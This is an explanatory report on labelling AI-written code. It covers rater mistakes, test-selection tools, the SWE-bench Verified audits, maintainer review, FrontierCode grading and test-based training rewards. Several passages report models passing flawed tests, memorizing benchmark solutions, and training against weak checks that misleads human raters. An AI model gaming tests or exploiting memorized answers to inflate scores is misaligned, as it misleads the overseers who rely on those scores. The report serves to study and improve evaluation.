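The model was small, and a stronger one might have learned to solve more of the problems. The training signal was also simulated, using a fixed pair of tests. A reward model trained on thousands of real labels would make different errors, and the experiment can't show whether training with one would mislead raters more or less. Wen and colleagues add that they did not vary the raters' skill and asked only whether each program was correct, so more detailed feedback might be more reliable.

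Chandna and colleagues object that the released code gave the model only the first 384 tokens of a problem during training, which cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Its answers could not exceed 384 tokens either. A model given only part of a problem will struggle to solve it, but may still pass the easiest tests.

Their main evidence comes from the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories, usually without seeing enough of the story to know the answer. When they supplied the full story, used a newer model and changed the prompts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the programming training or any of the human labelling, and they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cut-offs explained most of the programming result.

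In a reply printed with another version of the critique, the original researchers say that such cut-offs are common in widely used training software, and that they deliberately built flaws into the training signals to imitate flawed supervision. The training on the full suite is a better defence for the programming half. The same cut-offs probably applied there, and if so, they were not enough by themselves to mislead raters to the same degree. They could still have made the two-test signal more harmful.

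### People who stop checking early

A newer experiment suggests that longer deadlines alone would not fix the labels. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a bug that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could run the code on their own inputs.

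Participants found and fixed the bug in 28 of 71 tasks. Many people stopped because the code seemed finished. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the bug and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the bug, so the gap overstates the difference in checking time.

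Self-described beginners fixed 17% of these bugs and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with coding agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more by task, from 8% to 75%. Almost every rater in a group may therefore misjudge some kinds of program, and the group's average error rate would not show it.

Success also rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after people had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice may account for some of the increase. A labelling project could give raters similar feedback by mixing in programs with known bugs and telling raters which ones they missed.

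### Choosing the input for the rater

Wen and colleagues' raters had to come up with both the inputs and the expected outputs. A tool can do the harder part, finding an input that would expose a mistake.

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built such a tool for database queries. For each request, a model writes many candidate queries. The tool searches for a small database on which the most likely candidates give different results, and a person then picks the correct result.

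One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. This gives the wrong answer if Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat. A person who can't read the query can still see that "Alice" is wrong when shown those two students.

The tool allows for human error. In the test-suggestion tool that Fakhoury and colleagues studied, one wrong answer discards the correct program for good. Zhong and colleagues instead lower the probability of every candidate that disagrees with the answer:

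p(program | answer) ∝ p(program) × p(answer | program).

Suppose the first candidate starts at 60% and the second at 40%, and people pick the right result nine times in ten. If someone picks the second candidate's result, that candidate rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. The first candidate keeps the remaining 14%, and a later answer can restore its lead.

Eleven people who could not program labelled 240 requests in this way. Their combined answers selected a correct query 75% of the time, which matched the accuracy of the database experts who wrote the original labels. The model's first choice was correct 59% of the time. The tool can't help when every candidate contains the same mistake, because no input will make their outputs differ.

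Fakhoury and colleagues' tool picks tests on a similar principle. It runs each proposed test on all the candidate programs, counts the passes and failures, and divides the smaller count by the larger. A test scores 0.67 if two of five programs pass it and 0 if all five do. In a simulation that used the reference solution to answer every question correctly, asking up to five questions raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about 46 percentage points.

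The choice of questions also affects how many problems a model solves. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o-mini solved 75% of 47 APPS problems after four ordinary open questions about the task, and 87% after four questions chosen to be as informative as possible.

People also have to answer correctly, which depends on the kind of question the tool asks. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds with 18 computer science students. Some questions showed an input and asked for the correct output. Others described a situation and offered a choice of behaviours, such as whether a table with several rows for one user should produce one row per user or keep every row. The students answered 64.1% of the output questions correctly and 88.5% of the multiple-choice ones, in about the same time.

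The gain was largest for tasks with images, where people overlooked objects, and smallest for tables. The tool has to analyse every candidate program mathematically to write its questions. It does this for programs in small, specialised languages, and doing it for ordinary Python would be much harder.

None of these experiments used programs from a model trained against weak checks, the sort on which Wen and colleagues' raters did worst. Unit tests also don't suit every program. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that they "scale poorly in the wild" and may not match the user's expertise. It suggests giving people whatever makes the program easy to check, such as a rendered web page or a summary of how a data-processing program handled missing values.

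Model-written checks can have gaps too, and people are not good at spotting them. In the assertion experiment from the first section, Kaufman and colleagues also asked programmers to rate how completely each assertion captured what a function should do. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect. For example, the faulty assertion about numbers that lie close together checks nothing when the function returns "false", so a function that always returned "false" would pass it.

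## SWE-bench Verified: checking the tests themselves

Most of the programs in the experiments so far were short, and people had written the tests to grade them. But programmers spend much of their time changing large, existing software, whose developers wrote tests to protect it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) used such tests to label model-written code on 2,294 tasks from open-source Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers label whether the tasks and their tests were fair, and published 500 tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

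The 500 tasks became a standard measure of coding models. OpenAI stopped using them in February 2026, after a second audit found flaws that the first had missed.

### From an issue to a label

A repository holds a project's code and its history. On the website GitHub, users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. A developer who wants to resolve it submits a pull request, a proposed change that often includes new tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular repositories. They kept 11,407 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, and processed each one in four steps:

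1. They restored the code to its state just before the pull request.
2. They separated the new tests from the other changes, which became the reference solution.
3. They ran the tests without the reference solution and then with it.
4. They kept the task only if at least one test changed from failing to passing.

These fail-to-pass tests check whether a patch, or set of edits, resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the fix and check that a patch hasn't broken something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

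The model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests. It writes a patch, which the environment applies before running both groups of tests. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes. In the original paper, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

### Making old code run

Old code often fails with current libraries, so each task needs library versions from its time. Jimenez and colleagues built one environment by hand for each release of a project, following the project's installation guides. A separate environment for every task would have been more reliable but too much work. About half of the candidate tasks failed to install or run, and the researchers dropped them.

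Even then, results varied between computers. The benchmark's developers had relied on conda, which manages Python packages but doesn't remove differences between operating systems and users' settings. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) describes their switch to Docker images, which are saved copies of a complete environment from which different computers can start the same container. The images have three layers: common software, one of about 60 Python set-ups, and the code and libraries for the individual task. The developers checked the images by running the reference solutions, which passed consistently on 2,289 of the 2,294 tasks.

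This check is necessary because a missing library can make every correct patch fail, just as it can make a correct program fail on BigCodeArena. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its system. Some require libraries that conflict with the project's version, and others have tests that need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating. It also deletes each repository's later history because it contains the human fix.

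A missing library or function can also lead researchers to choose the wrong tests. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which automates the building of such benchmarks, calls this problem "error2pass". Suppose a test calls a function that exists only in the reference solution. The test fails on the old code because it cannot run, then passes once the reference solution is in place. It looks like an ordinary fail-to-pass test, but it rejects any patch that solves the problem without a function of that name.

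Some tests are "flaky", meaning they give different results on the same code, for example because they depend on timing. The environment requires every test to pass, so even rare failures add up. If each of 52 tests failed at random once in a thousand runs, the environment would reject a correct patch about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999^52). A flaky test might also happen to fail before the fix and pass after it, and so become a fail-to-pass test unrelated to the issue. Running each test many times on the reference solution exposes most of this flakiness.

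Building environments by hand is too slow for training, which needs far more tasks than a benchmark does. Poolside, a company that trains coding models, has indexed more than 800,000 repositories. Rowell and Kant explain in *Designing a world-class code execution environment* that the company's system first looks for familiar build files and applies fixed rules to them. These rules fail when, for example, a project lists a required library only in its written instructions, so Poolside trained an agent to read the instructions, try to build the project and work through the errors. The system also has to run the project's own tests, because an environment where they already fail is of little use for judging a patch.

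*SWE-Factory* used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to build environments for 671 issues in four languages. It produced 269 valid tasks at an average cost of 4.5 cents each. But the tests may not match the issue even when the image builds and runs, and OpenAI asked people to check for this in SWE-bench.

### The 2024 audit

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the 93 developers rated 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. All had experience with Python, though not necessarily with the projects involved. Before starting, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully.

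The developers answered two main questions about each task:

- Does the issue describe the problem clearly enough for someone to know what a solution must do?
- Would the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?

The annotators answered each question on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 and 3 meant a severe problem. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer, and could report any other serious flaw.

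Three developers rated each task separately. When they disagreed, OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one developer could remove a task. Suppose each developer notices a flaw 60% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will miss it 0.4³, or about 6%, of the time. But if each wrongly objects to a sound task 10% of the time, at least one of the three will do so 27% of the time. OpenAI accepted that it would discard good tasks, since it had plenty to choose from.

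The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other flaws, which left about 540. It kept as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour to fix, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

With the same supporting software, GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the new one. A larger share of easy tasks could explain part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been nearly impossible.

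### A reasonable fix that fails

One of OpenAI's examples of an unfair test comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a text-processing function accepts a `copy` option but ignores it, because its code always uses `copy=False`. The user linked to the line and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?"

A natural fix is to pass on the value that the user chose. In simplified form, the patch changes one line:

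```python
# Before
return self._tfidf.transform(X, copy=False)

# After
return self._tfidf.transform(X, copy=copy)
```

The option now works. But the project's developers had settled on a different solution while discussing the pull request, which the model cannot see. They decided to phase the option out and warn anyone who used it. A shortened version of their test is:

```python
expected = "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated ..."
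with pytest.warns(DeprecationWarning, match=expected):
    vectorizer.transform(documents, copy=True)
```

The patch above raises no warning, so the environment labels it incorrect. A model that guessed the developers' intention would probably fail too, because its warning would have to match theirs, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24. A better image or a repeated run would not fix the label. Someone has to compare the test with the issue and notice that the user never asked for a warning.

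### Wrong patches that pass

The audit focused on tests that reject correct patches. The developers could mention tests that were too easy to pass, but neither main question covered them. Researchers later found many such tests among the 500 tasks.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches from three coding agents that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's existing tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

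They then had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the reference solution. To exclude unstable tests, they ran each new test 20 times on both versions. For 29.6% of the patches, at least one test gave different results on the two versions.

One of these patches concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic simplification switched off, SymPy rejected the point (1, 2) with an error that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever simplification was off. With that patch, SymPy accepts (1, 2) but also accepts (i, 1), which it should reject. The reference solution fixes the check itself. Both solutions passed because the benchmark's tests didn't include an imaginary coordinate with simplification off.

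A patch can behave differently from the reference solution and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51, even with the issue, both patches and the test results available. They estimated that at least 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points.

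*UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the software that reads test results from the logs. It found 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct, and 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard changed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further in *SWE-ABS*, writing tests for code that the existing tests had not reached. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them, much as EvalPlus had added inputs to HumanEval. They strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent fell from first place to fifth, with its score dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%.

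Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect. The 51 undecided cases are a reason for caution about that figure, because stricter tests may also cover behaviour that the issue left open. Adding tests can therefore reduce false positives while creating new false negatives, unless someone checks each added test against the issue.

### Why OpenAI withdrew its support

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

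OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for behaviour that the issue does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found hard. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

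One flawed task comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams to show the types of variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a patch that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name fails before the diagrams are checked. Jimenez and colleagues searched the logs for import errors to remove tasks with this problem, the error2pass problem described above, but they missed this one, and the developers in the 2024 audit didn't remove it either.

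In another task, from SymPy, the original pull request resolved three issues. The task description includes the text of only one of them, but the model's patch has to pass the tests for all three.

OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in models' training data. It first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new option called `edit_only`, which was not clearly specified in the issue. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1.

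OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 exchanges per task, to see what they could reproduce. For some tasks, each model reproduced the reference solution or exact wording from the issue. Gemini reproduced the corrected line of code for one Django task when given little more than the task's number. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so these examples show that contamination occurred but not how much it raised the scores.

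Contamination and unfair tests make each other worse. Nothing in the Pylint issue suggests the name `get_annotation`, so a model working only from the issue can write a sound solution and still fail. A model that has memorized the pull request can use the name and pass, and its higher score would look like better programming.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

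### What came next

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Its tasks, like those in SWE-bench Verified, come from the history of real repositories, so its tests could have the same weaknesses.

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains the procedure. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents then investigated each one by reading the repository and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers had to form their own opinion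 before seeing the automated analysis, which reduced the risk that they would simply agree with it.

The researcher working with agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). They differed most on tests that were too weak, which the engineers considered the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the researcher in 4.1%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these counts exclude any flaws in them.

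The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the broken tasks. The instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers counted only 65.9% of the tasks as sound. A model that solved all of those and also passed every task with weak tests would score about 75%, so the best model must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered broken for other reasons. It may have guessed or memorized the hidden requirements, or the engineers may have counted some usable tasks as broken.

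No single public benchmark has taken over since then. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that companies increasingly publish scores on their own internal tests. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing how it chose or checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to enter other companies' training data, but outsiders cannot inspect the tests.

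Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of what its makers checked and removed, how they limited leaks, and which unstated details the tests require. OpenAI released all the developers' ratings in 2024, but it did not publish labels for individual tasks after either of the 2026 audits. Other researchers therefore can't remove the same tasks or check whether they agree with the labels.

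OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, takes another approach. A model receives a working program that it can run but not read, and its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an agent writes the tests, and each one must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program.

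The design also makes it easier to discover requirements that the documentation does not mention. If the original program prints two spaces, the model can run it and see them. But the model has to think of the inputs that reveal the required behaviour, and a test that passes this check may still be too weak to catch a subtle error. Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, has released 50 of its own with further checks for duplicate tests, faulty environments and ways to pass without doing the work.

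## Maintainers and expert reviewers: judging code that already passes

A project may not want a patch even if it passes sound tests. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to merge into the project's main code, reject some working code because it lacks documentation, duplicates an existing function or will be hard to change later. Their decision to merge or reject a patch is a human label on code that has already run successfully.

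### Working changes that were not ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a research group that evaluates AI systems, compares test results with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in environments with the necessary libraries already installed, without seeing the tests the original developers had written for their own solutions.

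The agent's changes passed all of those tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 issues and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is thin evidence about changes that pass. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had missing or poor documentation, three broke rules on formatting or types, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. The reviewers also found that one had incorrect core functionality despite passing the tests.

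One issue asked for a function that cuts out part of a string without splitting an emoji. The human solution counts the characters with `numGraphemeClusters`. The agent wrote a new helper to find where each character ends, and added checks that reject inputs of the wrong type. The developers' tests use only strings and whole numbers, so they can't detect either difference. Someone who knows the library has to decide whether it needs the extra code.

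The reviewers estimated that the four passing changes needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects have unusually high standards, and a short script for one person's use might not need any of these repairs.

### What the maintainers rejected

For a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a model or a person.

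METR could not keep the projects' automatic checks running on such old code, so the maintainers reviewed without them, knowing only that the patches had passed some tests. They were also told to ignore missing tests, which made the standard more lenient than usual.

The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the passing patches, depending on the model. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68% of those.

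METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than they did on the tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be accepted.

The division assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept a share s of good patches and a share e of bad ones, and t is the true share of good patches, the share they accept is

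t·s + (1 − t)·e.

Dividing the acceptance rate by s gives t, the share of good patches, only if maintainers never accept bad ones (e = 0). Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and accepted a failing patch for only one of 27 issues, which suggests that e is small. If that acceptance was a mistake and e is about 4%, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 47% of patches are good, rather than 50%. Bad patches that pass the tests are probably harder to recognise than those that fail, so the correction could be larger.

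The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch did not resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Only the first two mean that the tests had produced a false positive, since a low-quality patch can still do what the issue asked. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches were rejected for quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

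The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either higher project standards or a stricter reviewer.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

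### How FrontierCode grades a patch

A maintainer's review is too slow to repeat for every new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance. More than 20 maintainers created 150 tasks from 36 repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task.

Every task has a list of criteria, each of which is a blocker or a non-blocker. A maintainer would not merge a patch that fails a blocker, while failing a non-blocker is a lesser weakness, such as awkward style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

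| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs the maintainer's tests |
| It breaks nothing and follows formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands, which must finish without an error |
| Its new tests detect the problem | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| It changes only what it needs to | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits |
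| It is readable and follows the project's conventions | Has a language model grade it against written instructions |

Where good solutions could use different function names or error messages, a language model first adapts the tests to the patch. This should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified, but the model could change the tests so much that a faulty patch passes.

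The check on new tests is also imperfect. Like the "error2pass" tests in the previous section, a new test may fail on the original code only because it calls a function that the patch adds.

One of the tasks asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning that a C++ program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a longer warning and printed the rest directly. With the wording of the warning changed, its patch looked like this:

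```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Most users should not need it.\n";
```

The user sees the same text as if the whole message had gone through `LOG_WARNING()`, because both lines currently go to the same place. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second line will still go to the old place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero even though it prints the right output.

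To test the criteria, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. A Cognition researcher then reviews the task.

### The latest scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, more repositories, and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a bug is reported in one place and also exists in a related function, the patch has to fix both.

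Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the new version. The other scores in the table are Cognition's.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
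| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the patches clear every blocker, because no patch can score more than 100%. The share is higher if some of those patches lose points for style. The score does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches.

The scores also depend on how well the written criteria capture the maintainers' judgement. Maintainers who did not write the criteria could test this directly by reviewing a sample of the graded patches, but outsiders can't easily arrange such a review because Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the earlier version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

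### Preferences between working solutions

Maintainers share a project and its conventions. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked what programmers prefer when they share neither. They collected 2,944 pairs of Python solutions, each pair differing mainly in one respect: amount of commenting, modularity (division into smaller functions), complexity (computing time and memory required), or readability.

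The 73 annotators had a background in software engineering and a degree in computer science. They read the task, both solutions and a note on how the two differed, then chose a number from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. Three people rated each pair. In a pilot, rating took about 40 seconds per pair.

In one pair, both solutions compute Fibonacci numbers, and B has many more comments. One person strongly preferred B and rated the pair 5, while the other two preferred A and rated it 1. Mokhova and colleagues measure disagreement as the average difference between any two people's ratings. Here the differences are 4, 4 and 0, so the disagreement is 2.67.

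Across all pairs, the average difference was 1.74. It was highest for commenting (1.93) and lowest for readability (1.49). Two people who picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 35/18, or 1.94, on average. This comparison is rough because real annotators don't use every number equally often, but it suggests that one programmer's taste in comments does little to predict another's.

The researchers left out the usual agreement statistics, such as the kappa reported for BigCodeArena, because they did not want to treat any preference as the right answer.

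They also had five models rate the pairs. For a model, disagreement means the distance between its rating and the average of the three human ratings:

| Model | Average distance from the human mean |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.49 |
| Llama3-70B | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.89 |

Qwen's distance is measured from the human mean and the annotators' distance from each other, so the two figures don't show that Qwen agrees with people better than people agree with each other. In the Fibonacci example, the human mean is 2.33, so a model that answers 2 is only 0.33 away, although no annotator gave the pair a 2. The three annotators are on average 1.78 from that mean, compared with 2.67 from each other.

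Among the models, Claude had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.45. GPT-5 mini gave each rating about as often as people did, but often to different pairs. A developer who checked only the overall distribution would have missed this disagreement.

### Telling an error from a difference of taste

When two reviewers disagree, it helps to ask what would show that one of them is wrong. A bug-labelling rule published by AI Engineer, a developer conference organiser, counts a defect only if it has a concrete consequence, such as a crash or lost data, and excludes style and design preferences. If a function doesn't check that its input is within bounds, but every part of the program that calls it guarantees this, the missing check alone does not count.

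By this standard, some apparent preferences are claims that running the code could settle. In one pair, GPT-5 mini strongly preferred bubble sort, a simple sorting method, to merge sort, which is normally much faster on long lists. Its stated reason was that this merge sort copied data so often that it might be slower in practice. Mokhova and colleagues cite the case as an example of brittle reasoning. Timing both programs on lists of different lengths would show whether this merge sort is in fact slower.

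In another pair, the model preferred the slower of two programs for choosing items under a weight limit. Its stated reason was that the faster one returned only the total value, not the chosen items. The task description asked for both the value and the items, but also for the faster method. If the model's reason is correct, each program failed part of the request. The annotators were rating a preference, so their ratings can't show whether any of them noticed these failures.

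Running the code cannot settle whether a short function needs a comment on every line, so a team can only agree on a convention. After that, a patch that ignores the convention breaks a project rule, even if the same patch would be fine elsewhere.

The `LOG_WARNING()` dispute lies between these cases because the maintainer is predicting that the code will cause trouble when somebody changes it. A developer could partly test that prediction by redirecting `LOG_WARNING()` to a file and checking whether any part of a warning still appears on the screen. The test would confirm the weakness, but the maintainer would still have to decide whether it justifies rejecting the patch.

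### Recording "works" separately from "better"

If a form has only one field for the verdict, a reviewer who rejects a working patch for its style produces the same label as one who found a bug. A form could avoid this with three questions:

1. Does each program do what the request asked? The answers are "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and a "no" comes with the input or steps that show the fault.
2. Does either program break a written rule of the project, and if so, which one?
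3. If both programs work, which is better, in what respect, and by how much?

Without a "can't tell" option, raters may guess, and nobody can later separate the guesses from the checked answers. Requiring an input for every "no" lets a second person run the program on that input and confirm the fault.

METR's review form already separates some of this information. Besides the decision and the reason for rejection, the maintainers recorded how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, even though the maintainers rejected almost a third of them. So many of those rejections seem to concern finishing touches, which would not be clear from the decision alone.

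Separate labels also let developers follow Lu and colleagues in training and give every patch with a blocking fault a score of zero, so that tidy code never makes up for a bug. Developers can also change the weight of style later for a particular customer. Neither is possible if the stored label records only that A beat B.

For questions of taste, it is better to keep the individual ratings than to average them. For the Fibonacci pair, two people wanted fewer comments and one strongly wanted more, but the average of 2.33 looks like a slight preference for fewer. Knowing about the disagreement is useful when training a model that adapts to its user.

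### How much review could become automatic

Many of the problems raised in these studies can be found without a human reviewer each time. Three of the four passing changes in METR's first study had formatting or type problems, which standard tools can often detect in seconds. An agent could run these tools and correct its patch before anyone reviewed it. METR also suggests that better instructions might prevent some of the other faults, such as missing documentation.

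Reviewers' inconsistency is another reason to use automatic checks. The maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had accepted, whereas a fixed check gives the same result on the same patch every time. People also overlook faults. When Cognition audited its reference solutions, it often found edge cases that the merged code had missed, and in one case a security vulnerability. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the merged code.

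But a consistent check can still be wrong. If the maintainer's rule about `LOG_WARNING()` is too strict, FrontierCode will reject every patch that breaks it, including some that a second maintainer might have accepted. The model that grades readability may also share the weaknesses of other judge models, including preferences that differ from those of the people it stands in for.

Writing the checks also takes expert time. At 40 hours per task, the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours. That much time per task is worthwhile for a benchmark that will grade many models, but not for a single request that a rater could review in an hour.

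## Labels assigned by execution alone: training on function-level tests

Training a model takes far more labels than maintainers could write. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training with batches of 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 software tasks. A test suite can label all of them without a rater.

### From human ratings to test results

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the results of unit tests for Python exercises. A program received −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test. Because a single score for a whole program gives little indication of which part is at fault, they also trained a second model to predict which of the four results a program would get. They used its internal estimates to give feedback on smaller pieces of the code.

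*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also let the model read some of the test results. The model had up to three attempts at a problem, and after a failed attempt it saw which public tests had failed and any error messages. Separate private tests helped decide the reward, so the model could not earn it by copying expected outputs from the feedback. This training raised the share of contest problems Llama 3.1 70B solved from 27.5% to 40.1%. When the researchers replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the model became much worse at repairing its programs, which suggests it had learned to use the feedback.

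Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program such as a test runner computes the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. It recommends execution as the main reward for writing, translating and repairing programs whenever tests are available. Where possible, preferences about other qualities should count only once a program works.

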